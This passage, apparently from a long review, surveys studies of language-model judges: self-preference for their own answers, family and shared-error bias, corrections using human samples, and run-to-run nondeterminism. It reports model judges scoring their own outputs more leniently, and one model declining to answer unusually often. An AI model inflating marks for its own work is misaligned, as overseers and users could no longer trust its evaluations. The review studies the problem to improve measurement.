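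Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The table shows a few of the results, in percentage points.

| Judge and task | Preference for its own inferior answer | After subtracting the baseline | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
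| Qwen2.5 0.5B, following instructions | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. This is a serious correction to the earlier literature, but the average makes self-preference look rarer than it is. A judge whose figure turns negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets the judges that still favour themselves. On the mathematics problems, the average reduction was almost 99%, but Qwen2.5 72B still had a bias of 20 points. Strong models also make few mistakes, which leaves few questions to test them on. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B had a bias of 9.4 points across 29 questions, which narrowly missed significance.

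The control also depends on the two wrong answers being equally wrong, but one might contain a slip in the last line while the other is nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but less precise. The match is harder to guarantee for open tasks, where other models decide which answer is worse.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also used a baseline without the judge's own answers, but started from answers of nearly equal quality. Two outside models scored answers to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale, and Yang and colleagues paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. A judge counted as preferring an answer only if it chose that answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

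Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

The baseline corrects for judges that choose by position, but not for general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, which Yang and colleagues meant it to remove. It counts every pair of other models' answers in both orders, so by definition it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer both times. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself. The negative results are informative even so, because they show that a model's judgements needn't match its own way of writing.

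### Whether models recognise their own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed the best-known explanation of self-preference, which is that a model favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. By recognition they meant only that the model can tell its text from other text, and they did not claim that it has a concept of itself.

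Researchers showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each pair had one summary by the model itself and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The models also preferred their own summaries, and for each pair of models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. Two models can't both have written the better summary of the same article, so at least some of the preference was unjustified.

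Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their self-preference increased roughly linearly with it. Training on one set of articles had the same effect on another set.

Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These versions showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. To check whether fine-tuning had improved the summaries themselves, the researchers had the judges compare summaries from before and after, and the judges slightly preferred the earlier ones.

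This is good evidence of a link, but there is a more mundane explanation. The fine-tuned models learned to choose their own summary from a pair by answering "1" or "2", and they may have kept choosing it when asked which summary was better. The other training tasks don't rule this out, because none of them taught the model to pick its own text. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments don't prove the cause. They also didn't measure the quality of the summaries.

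Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary comparison, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they preferred other inferior summaries even more often. After correcting for this, their self-preference was between −18 and −23 points. These figures may be too negative, because the other summaries only had to lose to the same rival and could still have been better than the judge's own. The re-analysis therefore undermines the claim that these models favoured themselves, but it doesn't show that they were biased against themselves. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't repeat the fine-tuning, so the link between recognition and preference in the fine-tuned models remains unexplained.

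### True and false labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The models wrote nothing, so their wording couldn't identify them. A simple classifier still identified which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

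The ten models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten rated their own sets higher on average, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

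Including those two judges changed the figure to 0.18. A judge that gives every set similar marks will appear to favour its own if the other judges mark them low, just as a random ranker would in the medical study. A further analysis, which let self-preference vary by judge, gave a better reason for caution. The average was not significantly different from zero, but the spread between judges was about half a point, so some may have favoured their own sets while others did the opposite.

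Next, Chae and colleagues took pairs of sets that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed the judge each set twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Judges gave their own sets an average of 4.92 when these were labelled as their own and 4.50 when they were labelled as another model's. The other models' sets averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, and the real source made no detectable difference.

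Compared with their marks without labels, six of the ten judges gave higher marks to sets labelled as their own and lower marks to the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised marks, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the "own" label raised marks for novelty by 0.24 on a ten-point scale but lowered marks for feasibility by 0.12.

The medical study also tested labels, with almost the opposite result. When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind every answer on 200 of the questions, Answer Rank Bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 (a change of −0.094, 95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). This may be because a model can recognise its own answer from a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" only if it knows which version it is, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is explicit.

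Hiding names is a weak safeguard, since the bias was slightly larger when the names were hidden. It is still better to avoid telling a model that it wrote the text, which can easily happen when the model marks an answer it has just given in the same conversation.

Ansari and colleagues also checked whether their five criteria had caused the bias by rewarding a particular kind of answer. For 100 randomly chosen questions, they asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The bias was 1.26 places (1.16 to 1.36), almost the same as with the criteria.

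### Familiar wording

If the judges favour their own answers without being told which are theirs, they may be favouring text of the kind they write. Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its *perplexity*, which is lower the better the model predicts the words. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested favoured text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. On this account, a judge would favour similar writing by another author just as much, and its preference would not depend on recognising its own text.

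Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight models. If familiarity alone caused self-preference, the preference should disappear when a judge's own answers are compared with equally familiar ones from other models. Among the most familiar programs, judges were 1.48 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if the program was their own. The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions. Familiarity could therefore account for the small effects on medical answers and instructions, but not the large effect on programs.

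They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the recognition account, but a judge might also be more likely to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct to it. For simple instructions, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

Perplexity doesn't fully explain other preferences of model judges either. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in different languages. Its choices correlated only weakly with differences in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4), and it favoured English even when the perplexities were equal.

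Chae and colleagues regard their blind experiment as evidence that familiarity doesn't explain why models favour their own answers, since each judge should have found its own choice of story ingredients the most familiar. That conclusion seems too strong, because every set was drawn from the same 200 sentences, so the experiment removed familiar wording along with style. The result is what we would expect if familiar wording caused the preference.

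The two explanations also overlap, because a model could recognise its text by how familiar the wording is. Panickssery and colleagues suggest rewriting a model's answers so that it no longer recognises them, then measuring its preference again. But rewriting also makes the wording less familiar, so this wouldn't fully separate the two explanations. For unlabelled answers, a preference for shared style and habits explains the current evidence at least as well as recognition does. The label experiment shows that information about authorship can itself affect a model's preference.

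### What false passes do to a test score

The size of the error matters more to a test builder than its cause. Pombal and colleagues estimated it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against criteria written by people. Adjusted for general leniency, GPT-5's scores for its own answers were about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than those from a panel of five models. Gemma 3 4B's were nearly 11 points higher. The panel included a model from each judge's own family, so these figures may be too low.

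The effect on an ability estimate is less obvious. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly, and the scorer passes its wrong answers with probability f but never fails a right one. The observed success rate is

p + f(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the measured success rate is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. In item response theory, ability minus difficulty is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ a, where a is the item's discrimination. For an item with a = 1.5, a success rate of 0.5 means the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. A rate of 0.6 raises the ability estimate by ln(1.5) ÷ 1.5 = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation on the usual scale, even though the model is no more able.

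The harder the items, the more wrong answers there are to pass, and the larger the error becomes:

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Apparent gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

An adaptive test makes this worse, because the inflated estimate leads to harder items. The test converges on items that the model appears to pass half the time. With f = 0.2, the model actually gets those items right only 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5. Over a long test, the estimate therefore settles about 0.34 too high instead of 0.27.

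Self-preference accounts for only part of this. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as passed in its own answers as in those of unrelated models. If f is 0.2 for a model's own answers, the same ratio would make it about 0.13 for unrelated models. At p = 0.5, the scorer's mistakes would then add 0.17 to the other models' scores and 0.27 to the model's own. Only the difference of about 0.10 affects their ranking, but if the test has a fixed pass mark, the whole 0.27 counts.

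A tester who knows f can correct for it. The observed success rate follows the three-parameter model's formula for guessing, with f as the minimum probability of a pass. But the tester has to estimate f separately for each pair of scorer and examinee, using answers already known to be wrong. The value of f may also differ between items, since a scorer is more likely to miss a subtle mistake than an obvious one.

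## Checking model scores against an outside standard

To correct for a scorer's false passes, a tester needs answers that a different source has already marked. If that source is another language model, it needs checking too, so the procedure looks circular. Circularity doesn't always prevent progress, as scientists showed when they faced the same problem with thermometers.

### How thermometers passed a circular test

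*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells the story from philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. A liquid thermometer directly shows only how far its liquid has expanded. To turn this into a temperature, its maker has to know how the liquid expands as it warms, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer that already works.

Thermometers that use different liquids can give very different readings, even if they all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book.

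In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out whether mercury or alcohol made the more accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol thermometer 33.7, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and nobody could test that without a trustworthy thermometer.

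In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault checked only whether thermometers of one type still agreed with each other when he changed how they were built. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. When Regnault varied the density of the air inside air thermometers, their readings differed by no more than about 0.3°C, so he used air thermometers for high temperatures. His test ruled out mercury without assuming any theory of heat, though it didn't prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature.

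Agreement between different kinds of instrument was further evidence. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which measures temperature electrically) and alcohol thermometers, and all gave results of around −40°C.

A tester can apply Regnault's check to a model scorer by changing things that shouldn't affect the mark, such as the order of two answers, and rejecting the scorer if its marks change. Many scorers would fail this check. In *Who Judges Matters*, four model judges compared pairs of answers in both orders and named a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs. A judge that picked at random would name a different winner in only 50% of pairs, so these judges were partly following the order.

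Passing this consistency check proves much less than failing it, since a thermometer stuck at 20 would also pass. Regnault also assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, but an idea may not have only one correct originality score, since two competent raters can reasonably disagree.

The comparison with thermometers fails most clearly when agreement between instruments is used as evidence that they are accurate. Pouillet's result was convincing because thermometers based on air, alcohol and electrical circuits give wrong readings for different reasons. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may agree because they make the same mistake. Unlike a thermometer, which does not produce the heat it measures, a model may also have written the answer it is marking.

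### A second model from the same family

The simplest way to stop a model from marking its own answers is to have another model mark them. *Who Judges Matters* tested how much this helps when the two models are related. It used open-weight models from four families, and no judge saw its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared the answers from each pair of families, which made 9,312 comparisons in all. The preferred answer got one point, and tied answers got half a point each.

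The obvious calculation gives a misleading result. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.16 more points on average than it gave other answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers no more than the rest. This makes Qwen look biased and Yi look fair. But the panel as a whole thought the Qwen answers were the best and the Yi answers the worst. The researchers therefore looked at one family's answers at a time and compared the judges:

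| Answers from | Average points from the related judge | Average points from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Qwen and Yi favoured related models equally. The average difference was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Adjusting for human judgements of the same answers didn't reduce it, although the two human annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. The wording of related models was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this cut the estimated family effect by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar wording but doesn't prove it, because predictable wording may also be better.

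The true preference could be larger than 6.7 points, because the study counted a pair as a tie when reversing its order changed the judge's choice, which hides any preference the judge had. The study covers only open-weight models and open-ended prompts, so it provides little evidence about mathematics or code.

Replacing a balanced panel of all four families with one in which one judge was related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Not all of this is favouritism, because with judges this sensitive to order, almost any change of panel will alter some results. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

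Models that judge image captions show a similar pattern. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, asked 12 image-reading models to caption 4,500 pictures and then score all the captions. After adjusting for the quality of each model's captions and the strictness of each judge, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models, possibly because the models share components and training data. The adjustment rescales every model's results to the same spread, so it shows the direction of a preference but not its size in points. A weighted panel of judges reduced the preferences.

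### A second model from another company

Choosing a scorer from another company avoids some of this, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, random choices among them would match a third of the time. People would probably also match more often than that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a shared error misleads the tester whatever its cause.

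Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models from different companies may also be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used as a judge in this way overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. An invented example shows how a weaker model gets overrated. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80, so both are wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as right, and the weaker model scores 72 instead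 of 60.

Now suppose a stronger model gets 90 right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. The judge marks ten of its correct answers as wrong and accepts six of its ten errors, so it scores 86 instead of 90. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of 30, even though the judge favours neither.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Testers often hope that a panel of models will average out individual mistakes. It does, if the mistakes are independent. When k scorers' errors have an average correlation of r, the random error in their average has a variance of

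single-scorer variance × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With independent scorers, r is zero and the variance falls to one kth. Otherwise, the panel is only as good as this many independent scorers:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number is worth only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

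Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlated among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority vote of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right.

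| Dataset | Majority vote of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli concludes that a panel can't replace independent evaluation, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. But the comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the human answers to identify that model. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A tester without human answers doesn't know which judge to trust, and a panel at least protects against picking a bad one.

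Other panels do somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Once they accounted for shared errors, up to 28% of their comparisons between systems lost statistical significance. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the shared errors and choose the voting method before applying it to new answers.

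The formula describes only errors that vary from answer to answer. If all five judges add half a point to long answers, their average is also half a point too high. Averaging does reduce a bias that only one judge has. If one judge in five favours related models by 6.7 points and the others have no bias, the panel's average favours those models by about 1.3 points.

### A scorer that works differently

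A scorer that isn't a generative language model might make different mistakes, as Pouillet's thermocouple presumably did. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested this on survey responses written by a model. Some researchers have a model write what a survey participant might say, then have the same model convert it to a rating. Vera Pichardo calls this circular and compares it to a student marking their own exam.

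Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 responses in five personal styles, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude and GPT-4o then each rated the responses without knowing the intended ratings. A third method used embeddings to compare each response with five example statements, one for each point on the scale, and calculated a rating from the similarities. The table shows how far each method's ratings were from the intended ones.

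| Rated by | Exactly right | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the text | 73% | −0.23 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.229 |
| Embeddings | 50% | +0.08 | 0.870 |

The errors of the two language models varied about a quarter as much as those of the embedding method. Claude's error variance was 0.93 times GPT-4o's, so switching to another company's model made almost no difference. Vera Pichardo calls the reduced variation "variance compression" and treats it as a general property of language models when they rate text, whether or not they wrote it.

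Low variance in errors is normally good. The language models missed the intended rating less often than the embedding method did, and never by more than one point, while the embedding method missed by two or more points in 10% of cases. The language models' ratings may simply have been more accurate, so the study doesn't show that they were artificially uniform.

The intended rating is also an imperfect standard, because Claude may not have written what it was told to write. If it was told to write a text rated 4 but produced one that any reader would rate 3, then both language models were right to rate it 3. This would explain why both tended to give ratings that were too low, and why they agreed with each other on 86% of the texts. Human ratings of the 345 texts could have separated Claude's writing errors from the models' rating errors.

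The embedding method's best result is its small average error, but this average combines large errors in opposite directions. On questions about how easy something was, its ratings averaged 1.02 points higher than Claude's. Claude was exactly right on 82% of these and never off by more than one point, so the embedding ratings must have been at least 0.84 too high on average. By the same reasoning, they were at least 0.40 too low on questions about importance. The small average error suggests that these errors would cancel out in a large survey, but they wouldn't in a survey on a single subject.

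The embedding method was independent but less accurate than Claude. On 69 responses written by people, it matched the expected rating 65% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude. A different embedding model raised the 65% to 77%. The method also depends heavily on its example statements. In a pilot with 17 responses, replacing formal statements ("I am very dissatisfied") with natural ones ("Terrible. I was frustrated") improved its best result from 53% to 82%.

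Even different kinds of scorers can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human marks, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause could be shared training, or it could be the rubric, if human raters follow unwritten conventions.

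### A random sample scored by people

People can also mark a random sample of the answers, and the tester can use the sample to correct the model's average. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a model scores 1,000 answers and gives them an average of 3.8. People then score 100 of these answers, chosen at random, and on average they give 0.3 less than the model gave the same answers. The corrected average is

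3.8 − 0.3 = 3.5

The corrected average estimates the average score that people would have given all 1,000 answers. It works even if the model is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias directly. The remaining uncertainty is whether the 100 sampled answers are typical. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √100 = 0.08. Because the sample is a tenth of the whole set, the standard error falls to 0.08 × √(1 − 0.1) = 0.076. A 95% confidence interval for the corrected average runs from about 3.35 to 3.65.

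Usually a tester also wants to know how the examinee would do on other questions of the same kind. In that case the 1,000 answers are themselves a sample, which adds the variance of human scores divided by 1,000. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error becomes

√(0.076² + 1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.082

The 100 human scores alone would have had a standard error of 1 ÷ √100 = 0.10. Reaching 0.082 with only human scores would take 148 of them, so adding the 1,000 model scores reduces the standard error as much as adding 48 human scores would.

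How much the model adds depends on how closely its scores follow people's. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the example above implies a correlation of 0.68. At a correlation of 0.5, the model's scores add nothing. GPT-4's correlation was 0.55 in the German study of alternate uses, which would make 1,000 of its scores about as informative as ten human ones. Multiplying the model's scores by a suitable fraction before the correction raises the ten to about 37, because it gives scores that correlate weakly with people's less influence.

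Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the scorer is no better than the examinee, no correction method can cut the number of human scores needed by more than half. This limit applies when testing the strongest available model, since no better model exists to score it.

The tester also has to correct each examinee's scores separately. Suppose a model overrates its own answers by 0.5 and a rival's by 0.1. If the tester subtracts the average of 0.3 from both, the model keeps its unfair advantage of 0.4. Kim and colleagues likewise advise measuring the errors separately for each pair of judge and examinee. With 100 human scores for each of two examinees and the standard errors above, the difference between the examinees has a standard error of about 0.12, so the tester couldn't reliably detect a real difference much smaller than a quarter of a point.

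The sample has to be random, because people who mark only the answers on which the judges disagreed will miss the cases where all the judges agreed on a wrong mark. They should also mark without seeing the model's scores, which could influence their own. Even a perfect sample corrects only the average. Any single answer may still have the wrong mark, which matters if the score decides something for one person. And if the people marking are swayed by a famous brand, the corrected average will have the same bias.

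### Answers that a rule can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing a number with the answer key, running code on test cases or checking every step of a formal proof. It applies the same rule whatever the answer's style and whichever model wrote it. The rule can still be wrong, but people can inspect and correct it.

An automatic check covers only what someone has stated exactly. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the question's author meant, or that the proof is elegant or useful. Code can pass every test case and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test. If a model wrote both the question and the answer key, and the key is wrong, the check will consistently mark correct answers as wrong.

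The bigger risk is that the tester starts measuring what is easy to check. A program can count the uses someone lists for a brick and check how rare each one is, but it can't measure whether building a bookcase with bricks is a better idea than using one as a hat. Dropping such judgements would make the test more objective but change what it measures.

Answers with known correct marks can still help check scores on open tasks, much as the freezing and boiling points of water help calibrate a thermometer. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) tested seven judges with such answers. The judges' main task was to score predictions of people's behaviour against passages from their autobiographies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 took the test only after the main round of scoring. An exact copy of the passage should get a 5, and so should a copy followed by irrelevant padding. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave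 the exact copies 4.15 on average and the padded ones 1.20. GPT-4o gave 5.00 and 3.35, while the three Claude judges gave full marks to both.

This test is easy to run, and it exposed a serious fault in one judge. But real predictions are rarely exact copies, and a judge that does well on easy cases may do badly on subtle ones. Thermometer makers had the same difficulty outside the range of their fixed points. To measure the freezing point of mercury, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury kept contracting regularly until it froze. His assumption was reasonable, and other instruments later supported the result. A tester who assumes that a judge's accuracy on mathematics carries over to essays needs similar support.

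### Swapping the roles

If one model both answers and scores, the tester can have another model do the same and compare all four combinations. Here is an invented example:

| Scorer | A's answers | B's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 | +0.4 |
| Model B | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 |

Each model scores its own answers higher. If both add the same amount to their own scores, that amount is 0.25, and A's answers are better by 0.15, the average of the two differences. But the four scores would be the same if B were unbiased and A added 0.5 to its own, in which case B's answers would be better by 0.1. The swap shows that the result depends on the scorer, but it doesn't show which model's answers are better. To find that out, the tester needs scores from an unrelated model or, preferably, from people.

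A full swap would also rotate which model family writes the items. Three families and three jobs make 27 combinations, so most studies try only a few, and the choice matters.

Gulaya's study shows how easily such a control can go wrong. It tested whether a written description of how a person thinks helps a model predict what that person did. For each of 14 autobiographies, Anthropic's models produced descriptions from one half of the text, and also wrote and answered the questions about the other half. Three of the five judges on the main panel were also Anthropic models, partly because Gulaya left out two Gemini judges after the test with constructed answers.

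As a control, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote new questions about three of the people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them. One section of the paper calls both answering models non-Anthropic, but the paper's list of judges gives Anthropic as the provider of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how much the description raised each model's score on the five-point scale, with ranges where Gulaya calculated the result for several sets of judges.

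| Person | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georg Ebers | +1.05 | +0.77 to +0.97 | +0.16 to +0.20 |
| Yung Wing | +0.52 | +1.34 to +1.68 | +0.43 to +0.54 |
| Zitkala-Ša | −0.32 | +1.04 to +1.30 | −0.03 |

Gulaya reports that the description helped in seven of the nine cases. Only the three Gemini cases have an examinee from outside Anthropic, and the description helped in two of those, by about half a point or less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most overlap, because it had written much of the description it was reading and was also one of the judges.

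The larger gains for Claude are not necessarily an artefact. Gemini may have known more about these people beforehand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer unusually often, which may have lowered its score without the description and left more room for improvement. The judges also compared each prediction with what the person had written, which leaves less room for favouritism than a mark for originality would. But Anthropic models wrote every description and made up much of the judging panel. A stronger control would also have Gemini or GPT write descriptions, and would use judges from model families with no other role in the study. Gulaya lists human marking as a priority for future work because every examinee and judge in the study was a language model.

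## Keeping the instrument the same over time

If a clinic has a language model score patients' answers in January and again in June, higher scores in June could mean that the patients have improved or that the scorer has become more generous. Four things can change a model's scores while the answers stay the same:

- The scorer varies randomly from one run to the next.
- The provider puts a new *snapshot*, a fixed and dated version of a model, behind an unchanged name.
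- The provider withdraws the model, so the tester has to switch to another.
- The tester edits the prompt or the rubric.

Random variation mostly averages out over many answers. The other changes can cause drift by moving all the scores in one direction.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same output

In *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia*, Suthaharan, Castiello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4-turbo score how coherently 486 people described their strategies in a learning game. The scores were probably reasonable, since they correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of about 50 of the descriptions. They set the model's temperature to 0 "to ensure deterministic outputs", but this doesn't ensure that a second run would give the same scores.

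At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The text can still vary between runs, since the probabilities can differ very slightly. They differ because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010.

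Other people's requests change the order in which a server adds up numbers, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. The lab found that the same batch gives the same result every time. This means the explanation many engineers had given, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, hardly applies to language models.

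The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, it got the same answer all 1,000 times. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware.

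If a scorer writes only a number, tiny rounding differences can change the mark when two marks are almost equally probable. A scorer that reasons at length has many more places where its text can diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

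### How much repeated scores vary

*ListQA* (2026) tested the repeatability of scoring on factual questions whose answers are lists. GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times, at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score in all five runs, and no model's average score varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Essay marks can be much less stable, even at temperature 0. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked 60 essay scripts six times, and no script got the same total every time. The standard deviation was about 3 marks out of 100, and some totals varied by as much as 15. Marks for structured questions were stable. The model ranked the essays fairly consistently from run to run, but its ranking barely correlated with the human one.

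Raising the temperature makes a model's scores vary more. A scorer in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) rated 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The scores' rank correlation with the intended levels stayed at about 0.88, but this was an easy test because the responses came from three widely separated levels.

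Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation of the average compared with a single run. Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or enough to bring the 95% confidence interval for the mean within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Lin also warns that some research software stores replies and returns the same one to an identical request, which would make any scorer look perfectly repeatable. Averaging doesn't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong. In Sunkavalli's essay study, nine of the twelve models were consistent enough after one run and the rest after two, but extra runs didn't bring their scores closer to the human scores.

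### A new model behind the same name

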